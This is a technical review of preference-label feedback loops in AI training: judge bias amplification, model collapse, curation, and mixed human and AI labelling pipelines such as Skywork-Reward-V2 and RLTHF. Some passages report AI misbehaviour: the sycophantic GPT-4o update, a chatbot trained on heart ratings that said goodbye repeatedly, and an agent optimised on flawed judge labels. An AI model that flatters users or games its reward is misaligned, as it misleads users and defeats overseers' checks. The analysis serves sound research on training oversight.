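| 10% | 1.8 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With 10% human labels, the pool's lean settles at 18 points and the judge's at 20, as in the length example. A judge that chooses the longer answer 70% of the time could therefore come from a loop that added only 2 points a round. With no human labels, the lean grows without limit under the formula. A real judge's lean would stop growing at 50 points, after 25 rounds, because the judge would then choose the longer answer every time.

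The example assumes that judges pass on their lean in full, that each adds the same amount, and that every round uses only new labels. The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If each judge amplified the lean it inherited by 12%, having 10% human labels would no longer stop the growth, because 0.9 × 1.12 is more than 1. Using the same outside judge in every round would avoid this loop. That judge's bias would enter the labels each time but would not grow.

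Now suppose that annotators copy 30% of the "human" labels from the current judge. The recorded human share is 10%, but the true share is 7%, so the lean settles near 27 points instead of 18. The difference is small at first. After five rounds, the lean is 8.1 points instead of 7.4. Comparing the judge with the supposedly human labels wouldn't reveal the copying either. The judge eventually has a lean of 28.6 points and the contaminated labels have a lean of 8.6, so the measured gap is 20 points, which is what the developer would expect if 10% of the labels were genuinely human.

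The bias accumulates because the developer pools the labels. If the developer instead used the human labels to measure the judge's lean and subtract it in every round, genuine human labels would remove it completely. With 30% copied labels, the correction would miss 30% of the judge's lean each time, and the lean would settle at 0.9 points.

### Model collapse and accumulating data

Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of model collapse, first released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained statistical models, image models and language models in successive generations, each on a fixed number of samples from the one before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that collapse happens because a model samples rare events less often, so each generation loses a little more of them. For example, a phrase that occurs in one text in 1,000 has a 37%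 chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 texts. If the next model learns only from a sample without the phrase, it may never produce it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this design throws away the original data, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. The models' error on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on equally large but fully synthetic collections also got worse, though more slowly, so size alone didn't explain the difference.

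GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so this experiment compared keeping the original data with discarding it, not human text with AI text. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates faces. The model's error still rose slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

Their proof uses linear regression, with the same inputs in every round and a model that supplies only the answers. This is closer to labelling than to writing stories. Each round adds random noise to the answers. If new answers replace old ones, the expected squared error after n rounds is proportional to n. If they accumulate, it is proportional to

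1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65.

The proof relies on the noise being independent from round to round, so that errors partly cancel. A judge's lean always points the same way, so in the same formula it adds up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. Suppose the developer in the lean example begins with one round of human labels, keeps every label and collects no more from people. The lean reaches about 5 points after 20 rounds, 8 after 100 and 13 after 1,000. Accumulation greatly slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If 10% of each new round is human, the lean after 20 rounds is about 4 points with accumulation instead of 16 without it, but it still approaches 18 eventually.

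Later theory has concentrated on how much real data a loop needs. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, bound the error after i generations when every training set contains a share α of real data. The part of their bound that comes from drift between generations is proportional to

(1 − (1 − α)^i) / α

This is the lean example's formula, apart from a constant factor. The drift term grows in proportion to i when α is close to zero and levels off when α is fixed at a positive value.

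*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more alarming-sounding result, a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. That can be true even if accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit. In the length example, the error of a pool with 0.1% AI labels would stop shrinking at 0.02 points however large the pool became, but few developers would care about an error that small. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions of model collapse vary, and its own definition compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

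Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats collapse as largely avoidable in practice. It associates collapse with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and recommends using human data and varied teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering strongly for quality. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also stresses keeping the ratio of real data high enough. However, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), nobody has established how little outside grounding is enough.

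Filtering out bad text requires a standard of quality, so if an AI judge applies the filter, the judge's preferences may enter the feedback loop.

### When the model supplies only the labels

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a loop much closer to preference labelling. Their motivating example is a photo website where some users tag pictures by hand and others accept a model's tags. The developer later collects all the tags and trains a new model on them. The photos always come from the same distribution, so only the labels feed back.

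In each round, people label m new examples and the latest model labels k, and all of them join the existing data. Suppose a newly trained model's predictions are never more than δ more biased than its training data. The theorem then limits the total bias, however many rounds follow, to

δ × (m + k) / m

When δ is 2 points and the human share is 10%, the limit is 20 points, the same as the judge's final lean in the example.

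Whether a feedback loop amplifies an imbalance in the labels depends largely on how the model chooses a label when it is uncertain. For example, a dataset might label two-thirds of its photos of health workers "nurse", though each worker could equally well be a nurse or a doctor. A model trained on it that always chooses the most likely label will label every new such photo "nurse". If the model instead draws labels at random in the learned proportions, two-thirds will still be "nurse", and the next model will learn roughly the original balance.

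The experiments varied in how strongly the bias grew:

| Task and measure | Share of new data from the model | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, increase in predictions of "dog" | 50% | 0 | 0.3 points |
| Image classification, increase in predictions of "dog" | 80% | 0 | 0.8 points |
| People in photos, predictions of "female" | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| People in photos, predictions of "female" | 80% | 90% | 97% |
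| GPT-2 with random sampling, quotation marks per text | 80% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-2 with a search for likely text, quotation marks per text | 80% | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The photos of people covered activities in which about 70% of the original labels were "female". The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points, and even a steady supply of 50% human labels could not prevent the bias from growing further. In the dog experiment, having more data raised the classifiers' accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 points while their bias increased, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

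If an AI judge gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being better on every pair, recording only its top choice produces labels that favour the longer answer 100% of the time. Recording the probabilities keeps the figure at 60%, which is another reason to store them with AI preference labels.

Repeated training is not harmful in itself. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds in which the same large reward model, used in place of people, labelled responses from each new policy. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score rises on the reward model trained on these labels, but the labeller does not rate its responses any higher. It tended to fall from round to round because the labeller never changed, so each round corrected the last, although a little remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the labels from all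 rounds worked much better than using only the latest.

### Selection by preference

Preference judgments can also affect a feedback loop by determining which outputs the next model is trained on. The image generator Midjourney offers users four images for each prompt, and the dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users chose to enlarge. Such a dataset reflects human choices but lacks the rejected images that ordinary preference labels would include.

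Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this kind of curation. In every round, the model generates K candidates and a user picks one, with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model trains only on the winners. When K is very large, the probability of an output x after t rounds is proportional to

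p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

where p₀ is the original model's distribution. This is the ideal RLHF policy when the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 1/t. More rounds of selection therefore correspond to a weaker penalty and push the model further towards high rewards, although it never sees a reward or a rejected candidate.

Their main theorem is that the loop converges to only the highest-reward outputs, which keep their original relative proportions. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two equally common answers. Each round multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5. After ten rounds, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives the longer answer 98% of the time. This happens even though the choices are genuine and unbiased, and 40% of people prefer the other answer. With fewer candidates per choice, the loop takes longer to reach the same result.

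Mixing in data from the original distribution limits the change. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still rises above its original level, and they bound how far the model can drift. The bound applies only if the curated share is below 1/K, where K is the number of images users choose from. With four images, the limit is 25%.

They tested the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator converged on aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class proportions still grew uneven, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes. When two-thirds of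 the training data were real, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward rose before levelling off.

Real data offer less protection when attackers corrupt some of the choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this in a similar loop. Adding a limited amount of real data brought the images closer to the real distribution but did not defend against the attack.

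*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) adds a second chooser. A model's owner first selects outputs for training, and the public then selects from what the new model produces. If both like the same outputs best, the model converges on those. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared favourites remain. If there is no overlap, the owner's favourites take priority under the theorem, and the public only influences which of them remain.

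The paper also proves that when the two sets of favourites differ, no such loop can do all of the following: keep outputs that only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point.

The owner's advantage seems less secure than the other results. In Ferbach and colleagues' large-K limit, the owner's choices multiply an output's probability by e^(r_owner) and the public's choices multiply it by e^(r_public). The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the outputs with the highest total reward would survive. The advantage presumably comes from the paper's assumption that the model matches the owner's selection exactly after each round.

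The experiments used points on a plane and GPT-2 models whose owner and public had preferences about response length. When both wanted four words, the average length converged on four within ten rounds. When their preferences didn't overlap, it settled at around four. But the paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the second range fits the theorem.

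The arrangement is similar when a developer uses an AI judge to filter responses before showing them to people. The records might accurately describe the final choices as human, although people never saw the responses that the judge removed.

**Two connected models.** *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mix of real data, raw synthetic data and human-curated synthetic data, some of it from the other model. It proves that the two models stabilize if the share of real data is large enough. The main theorem gives the change in each model's reward when one of them receives slightly more curated data. This change depends on the direction in which curation pushes the model and on how the other model's responses alter that push, so more human curation can lower the reward it was meant to raise.

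Their numerical example connects a text model and an image model so strongly that repeated training would drive both away from the balance point. The same reversal occurs with a weaker connection, where the loop does settle. Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe the text model, and people reward a. The image model's two numbers are (−a + 3b)/7 and (3a + 5b)/7. In each round, the text model copies the image model's numbers, and curation then adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b.

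The value of a rises from 0 to 1 in the first round, then falls, becoming negative in the sixth round and settling at −1. Without curation, a would have stayed at 0, so a developer who stopped after five rounds would have concluded that curation helped. Curation directly raises a in every round, but it also lowers b, and the image model turns the lower b into a lower a.

In simulations with 24 numbers per model, more curation of one model raised both models' rewards when the connection between them was weak. When the connection was strong, the curated model still improved but the other got worse. The paper also tested a pair of image generators and a pair of small language models, one for summaries and one for paraphrases. It reports that more curation did not always improve alignment. Developers who train on AI labels or responses from another company's model may be part of such a system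 without being able to see the other half.

Most of this theory treats human preferences as fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards the model's outputs. They cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants can shift users' opinions on the subject they are writing about.

If the model trains only on outputs that users choose, their theorem describes "winner lock-in", in which an output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely and users come to prefer it. The proof only covers outputs that already make up at least three-quarters of what the model produces. With enough reference data in every round, the system instead reaches the same balance from any starting point.

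The reference share needed to guarantee this could be impractically high. When preferences affect choices moderately strongly, the paper's bound allows one round of selection to magnify differences by a factor of about 139. Cancelling that would require more than 99% of the training data to be reference data. The bound is probably very loose, so a much smaller share may be enough in practice. The paper reports that experiments with image generators and GPT-2 support the theory.

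Changing preferences would also affect the lean example. If people adopted 30% of the current judge's lean, the effect would be the same as if they had copied 30% of the answers. The lean would again settle near 27 points, measured against what people originally preferred. But people would have made these labels themselves, so a developer could not find the cause from records of who made them. The developer would need labels from before the change, or from people who had used the model less.

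### Models that label their own outputs

*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a real preference-label loop with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers first trained the model with a version of DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6% of the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset. In each later round, the model generated eight images per prompt and ranked them using DPO's implicit reward, and the best and worst images became a new labelled pair. The researchers then trained the model again on a mix of these new pairs and some of the original human-labelled ones.

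The second round was repeated without the human pairs to test whether those pairs mattered. All three measures are automatic scores, and higher is better.

| Training stage | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 20.80 | 0.0715 | 26.38 |
| Round 1, mixed | 20.89 | 0.1137 | 26.49 |
| Round 2, mixed | 20.95 | 0.1729 | 26.65 |
| Round 2, no human pairs | 20.86 | 0.1564 | 26.55 |

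Without human pairs, the second round did worse than the mixed version on every measure. The paper calls this a significant performance drop, but only PickScore fell from the first round, by 0.03, and the other two scores kept rising. The table gives no margins of error. The paper's other observations are more worrying. Images from different random starting points became similar, the model's scores for its own images became inflated, and its preference judgments became less accurate.

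The experiment used the same 50,000 human pairs throughout, so old labels were enough to help over two rounds, even though they covered images from an earlier source and the model's own images kept changing. An ablation of one round can't show whether they would still be enough after ten rounds.

*CREAM* (2024) describes a similar problem in language models that reward their own answers. Overconfident judgments produce unreliable labels, which accumulate over rounds of training, particularly in small models with around 7 billion parameters. It proposes comparing the rewards from different rounds and relying more on labels where those rewards agree. This should reduce random errors, but labels affected by a bias that every round shares would still look consistent.

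Optimisation can also exploit a judge's mistakes within a single loop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system used an evaluator's scores to revise an AI agent's instructions automatically. A bug had reversed some labels, and the optimised agent scored better but did its task worse because the search kept favouring changes that the wrong labels rewarded.

### From generated data to labels

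The results of Taori and Hashimoto and the regression proof of Gerstgrasser and colleagues apply most directly to preference labels, because in both the inputs stay fixed and only the answers feed back. The theories of curation apply less directly because they assume the next model is trained on the chosen outputs themselves, without RLHF's reward model or its penalty on drift. Developers who use RLHF can also restart each policy from the same base model. Wolf and colleagues found this robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Restarting prevents changes in the policy from building up directly, but a bias can still pass from round to round through the labels.

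A safe proportion of human labels cannot be inferred from a safe proportion of human-written text, because such text can preserve rare words and facts without showing which of two answers people prefer. A model trained on 90% human text could still become increasingly biased if all its preference labels came from earlier versions of itself.

Real developers also change the base model, the judge and the instructions between rounds, and each change could increase, reduce or reverse the lean. Measuring this requires fresh human labels and a record of which judge and round produced each AI label. A developer would need about 4,900 human labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2 points that the first judge adds. By the tenth round, when the lean is 11.7 points, about 140 would be enough, but nine more rounds of models would already have learned from the biased labels.

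## Reports from teams that built mixed datasets

Developers with a large pool of labels can't have people check all of them, so they have to decide which ones to trust, relabel or discard. In two pipelines from 2025, the teams based these decisions on each label's origin. One team collected existing preference data and cleaned it. The other had a language model label everything, then sent the likely errors to people.

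### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and called the collection SynPref-40M. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses that a model wrote. The team kept 26 million pairs to train a family of reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2.

Pairs that already had human labels went into the pool for the first stage, in which people did some of the checking. Most of the others went to an automatic second stage. The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and sorted the new labels by origin. Labels that people had verified formed a *gold* set, used mainly for validation, and labels from language models formed a *silver* set, used for training. The team repeated these steps for eight rounds:

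1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and keep the version that best predicts the gold ones.
2. Find gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool.
3. Have several LLM judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. Add the judges' labels to the silver set and any new human-verified labels to the gold set.

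In step 2, the software retrieves more pairs where the reward model is weakest, so more of the new labels go there. The number depends on p, the probability the reward model gives to the response people chose. If p is 0.5 or less, the software retrieves up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.95.

For the second stage, the team trained a separate "gold" reward model on human-verified labels only. A pair kept its original label if the gold model and either the LLM judges or the best first-stage reward model agreed with it. To test the filter, people judged a random sample of pairs that different filters had kept.

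| Filter | People agreed with the kept label |
|---|---|
| Two older reward models together | 71% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% |
| Gold model | 84% |
| Gold model and best first-stage model | 86% |

The gold model was a better filter than the first-stage model, which had learned from AI labels. Separating the labels by origin made this second check possible. If the sample is representative, people would still dispute about 14% of the labels the combined filter kept, or roughly 3.6 million out of 26 million.

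People also preferred the opposite label for 92% of the sampled pairs that the combined filter had marked for reversal. Liu and colleagues trained an experimental model on the 26 million pairs plus reversed pairs from the discarded 14 million. This raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model. They caution that they did not check the reversed pairs rigorously.

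### What people contributed

Each round of the first stage depends on the one before, so the team could not rerun the whole pipeline for every test. Instead, it compared ways of filtering data in a single round. Filtering by LLM judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the LLM judges similar gold pairs added 0.9 points.

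AI curation helped more in a longer test. Over eight rounds, filtering with LLM judges and a reward model but no human guidance raised the score from 71.0 to 74.2. With human guidance, the score reached 79.0. The reward models used in the version without guidance seem to have come from the main pipeline, so human labels may have indirectly contributed to its result.

The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on the whole dataset. An ensemble of all their judges averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, slightly more than the reward model trained on 26 million pairs, and did particularly well where answers could be checked. The gain of 0.1 points is therefore a poor guide to what today's judges could contribute.

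Another experiment compared three ways for people to judge the pairs. The starting reward model scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus attributes written by a model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The attributes included the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good response needed, and a guideline for judging the pair. People checked 500 of these descriptions and accepted the task type in 96.2% of them and the objectivity rating in 87.4%.

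The same annotators used all three procedures, but on different pairs so that they could not rely on memory. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from bare judgment, and the further 0.7 points from the attributes is only slightly larger than the initial difference. The 2.1 points from the full protocol are harder to explain by the choice of pairs.

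The benchmarks may also favour labels made with AI help. Liu and colleagues note that most of the benchmarks' labels came from models or automatic methods. This matters little when a benchmark tests whether code runs, but on questions of taste, consulting an AI may simply make annotators' labels more like those of the AI that labelled the benchmark.

### What a human/AI tag would hide

Liu and colleagues call their full protocol human annotation, but it produces AI-assisted labels. Tagging labels only as "human" or "AI" would put these in the same category as unaided human judgments, although reward models trained on the two kinds of label differed by 2.8 points.

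LLMs assisted the annotators extensively. For objective questions, an LLM often judged each response correct or incorrect in advance, so annotators no longer had to consult one themselves. They generally still read the responses, but they spent as little as ten seconds on some pairs, which leaves little time for an independent check. They were not allowed to rely entirely on LLMs, but a finished label doesn't show whether they followed that rule.

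The team later relabelled the gold pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the gold ones.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLM with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLM with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The paper presents this as evidence that the combined method outperforms people working alone. But the gold labels came from people with AI tools, so the table measures how well each method reproduces AI-assisted judgments. On objective questions, a search or a code test may well have made those judgments more accurate. On subjective questions, a method that matches those judgments more often doesn't necessarily reflect people's preferences better.

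The sources also overlap. Annotators could consult GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were also among the models that wrote the attributes and among the LLM judges. If one of these models made the same mistake in all three roles, the mistake would look like agreement between people and AI. The examples in the last row also came from the gold set, which gives that method a further advantage.

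A human/AI tag would hide differences among the AI labels as well:

| Label | How it arose | Likely tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | A person decided, with a model-written guideline and optional AI tools | Human |
| Silver | Several LLMs decided after seeing similar gold pairs | AI |
| Kept in the second stage | An earlier dataset's label passed the automatic checks | AI |
| Reversed | The team swapped the chosen and rejected responses after the checks | AI |

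Someone who found a systematic error in the silver labels would want to examine the judges and their examples. For a kept label, they would need to know which dataset it came from and who judged the pair there. For a reversed label, they would need the original choice, because the reversal may have introduced the error.

Some pipelines separate preference data by what annotators supplied besides their choices, such as written critiques. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that write a critique before choosing a response. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with preference labels only. The larger group included human-labelled dialogues from Anthropic, so the split did not separate human labels from AI labels. A model turned the human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover, and another model learned to write such lists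 for the remaining pairs. The method beat the alternatives they tested on seven benchmarks. To build a dataset like this, developers need to keep annotators' reasons as well as their choices.

### Sending likely errors to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to reduce the number of human labels by sending people only the pairs that an AI judge had probably got wrong. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works as follows:

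1. An LLM labels every pair.
2. The software trains a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's and sorts the pairs by this gap.
4. It reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends pairs with slightly higher gaps to people.
5. It trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable, then repeats the process from step 3.

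A large positive gap means that the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. A negative gap means that it scores the rejected response higher, even though that label was in its training data. This can happen when a label conflicts with a pattern in the rest of the data. If most labels favour accurate summaries, for instance, a label favouring an inaccurate one will tend to have a negative gap.

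The sorted gaps form a curve that falls steeply at both ends. The software uses the bend near the top, called the elbow, to mark where labels become reliable. If the gap there is 2, the software reverses labels with gaps below −2 without human review, because the reward model's scores contradict them as strongly as they support the labels at the elbow. Human labelling starts at −2. The method also leaves out AI labels near the doubtful region, with a wide margin in early rounds and a narrower one later.

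Each human label appears four times in the training data, which gives it a weight of 4. Repeating the labels eight times or not at all worked less well. In another test, the team removed both the repetition and the margin. After five rounds, accuracy on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.0% at the start. The human labels had almost no effect when simply pooled with the AI labels. The method therefore requires a record of which labels came from people, at least during training.

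In the main experiments, GPT-4o supplied the initial labels. The team ran the method on a quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter per round, or 1% of the whole dataset. After people had labelled 6% of the dialogues, accuracy on new pairs had risen from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%.

The final reward models then relabelled the full datasets, and the team used the relabelled data to train policies with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies' answers with those of a model that had not been trained on preference labels. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

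| Training labels | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels after correction by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting worked clearly better than random selection on dialogue. The comparison with full human labelling is less straightforward because no new annotators took part. The "human" answers came from existing datasets that Xu and colleagues had altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels that differed from its predictions, so every "human" label matched the model's prediction.

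The correction improved the trained policies, so it probably fixed more labels than it damaged. But it also made the labels more consistent and presumably easier for another reward model to learn. Real annotators would be less predictable on the hardest pairs. The 6–7% figure also leaves out the full set of human labels used in the correction. The experiment shows that the method can recover a consistent standard from a few answers, but the saving with real annotators could be smaller.

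The final DPO datasets are hard to tag as human or AI. A reward model assigned every preference label in them, and that model was trained on GPT-4o's labels and on "human" labels that another reward model had corrected.

### Why selected labels mislead an audit

Choosing which pairs people label makes sense when the aim is to improve a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs whose responses have nearly equal rewards, because a human label on an ambiguous pair gives the model more information. But an auditor can't treat the selected pairs as a random sample.

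Suppose an AI judge has labelled 10,000 pairs and 2,500 of its labels are wrong. The developer sends the 600 most doubtful pairs to people, who find 420 errors. An auditor who mistook those 600 pairs for a random sample would estimate the judge's error rate at 70% instead of 25%. Checking only the pairs the reward model was most confident about would make the estimated error rate too low. Xu and colleagues check a few such pairs, but only to make sure the judge has understood the task.

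The earlier debiasing methods can handle unequal selection by giving each human-labelled pair a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. That doesn't work if the software always takes the lowest-ranked pairs, because the others have no chance of selection. The developer could solve this by also sending people a random 1 in 20 of the remaining 9,400 pairs. These 470 pairs would contain about 104 errors, each standing for 20. The estimated error rate would be

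(420 + 20 × 104) / 10,000 = 25%

with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The auditor would need to know which pairs the developer had chosen for their scores and which at random. A tag saying that a person had labelled both groups would not be enough.

Random checks also catch errors that targeted checks can miss. In the length example with 76% agreement, the judge chooses the longer answer in 70 of every 100 pairs and is wrong in 22 of those. It chooses the shorter answer in the other 30 and is wrong in 2. A reward model trained on these labels learns to favour length, so it gives every label for the longer answer a positive gap and every label for the shorter answer a negative one.

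The software would flag the labels for the shorter answer, only 7% of which are wrong, and accept the labels for the longer answer, 31% of which are wrong. Real responses differ in more than length, so a reward model has other information to use. Still, a reward model trained on a judge's labels is best at finding labels that break the judge's usual pattern, and a systematic bias is part of that pattern.

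Liu and colleagues' gold labels also come from a non-random sample, because annotators gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they could not decide. The LLM judges' 75% agreement with the objective gold labels therefore doesn't measure their accuracy across the 40 million pairs.

### Giving user ratings a weight

Developers can also combine sources by training a separate reward model for each and adding the rewards. This can go wrong, as it did with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

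OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. ChatGPT's training already used several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers.

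In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 points below a plain one, while the user-rating signal scores it 1 point higher. With a weight of 0.1 on user ratings, the plain reply wins by 0.1. Raising the weight to 0.3 makes the flattering reply win by 0.1, even though the labels are the same.

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released it. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

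The case is relevant to how much weight to give each source. It does not show whether human labels are better than AI ones, because the ratings came from people and OpenAI does not say who or what supplied the labels behind the primary signal. OpenAI also did not publish the weight it gave each signal or a test of the update without the ratings. The new data and changes to ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed, so the size of the ratings' effect is unknown.

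In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a controlled experiment at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji from users. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on expert annotators' judgments, and varied only the weight of the heart reward. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

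| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Across ten earlier chatbots, the average score from the reward model for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from users. This shows that a source can predict users' clicks very well even when it should have a low weight.

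Both the hearts and the expert judgments would have the tag "human". Han and colleagues could change the weight on hearts alone because they trained a separate reward model for each source. A developer that pools user ratings and annotators' choices in one dataset needs a more specific record of their sources to change the weight on user ratings alone.

### Tests by other teams

The teams that build these datasets choose which comparisons to run on their own pipelines and which benchmarks to report, and they have more reason to publish methods that worked than methods that failed. The Skywork models are public, so other researchers have been able to test them on different questions.

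Liu and colleagues reported strong results on a benchmark that tests whether style distracts a reward model from content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They had a model lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems without changing the result. Several of the newer reward models became more likely to prefer a short wrong answer over the long correct one. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove a preference for long answers introduced the opposite bias.

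All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models could have learned this from annotators or judges who favored confident answers, but finding those labels among 26 million would require a record of where each came from.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the largest Skywork-Reward-V2 model on a more specialised task, in which a chatbot may draw on stored memories about the user. The model matched people's choices in 52.9% of 291 comparisons. Always choosing the more common type of answer would have scored 55.0%, but this difference is well within the margin of error. Behind the low score was a much clearer bias towards responses that used the memories. When the model could see the memories, it chose these responses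 81.1% of the time, while people chose them 45.0% of the time.

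## Human labels made with AI help, and tests that detect them

Most of the methods described so far depend on labels that people are supposed to have made themselves. If annotators copied some fraction of those labels from an AI judge, a correction built on them misses the same fraction of the judge's bias. That fraction depends on how often annotators use AI, with or without permission, and on whether anyone can detect it.

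### Contractors dismissed for using AI

Cox (2026) found that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. The investigation, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, was published by the technology news site 404 Media and drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand people.

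Some of this work resembles preference labelling. A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) had reported that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information. They rate and critique ChatGPT's responses, checking among other things that they are not too sycophantic. A contractor who pasted such a conversation into an outside chatbot would also be sharing a stranger's private messages.

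Some contractors review others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They are told to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They are not allowed to use GPTZero or any other AI-detection tool, because the instructions describe such tools as unreliable, and they are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They are also told not to tell the people they suspect what gave them away, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-generated, and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes.

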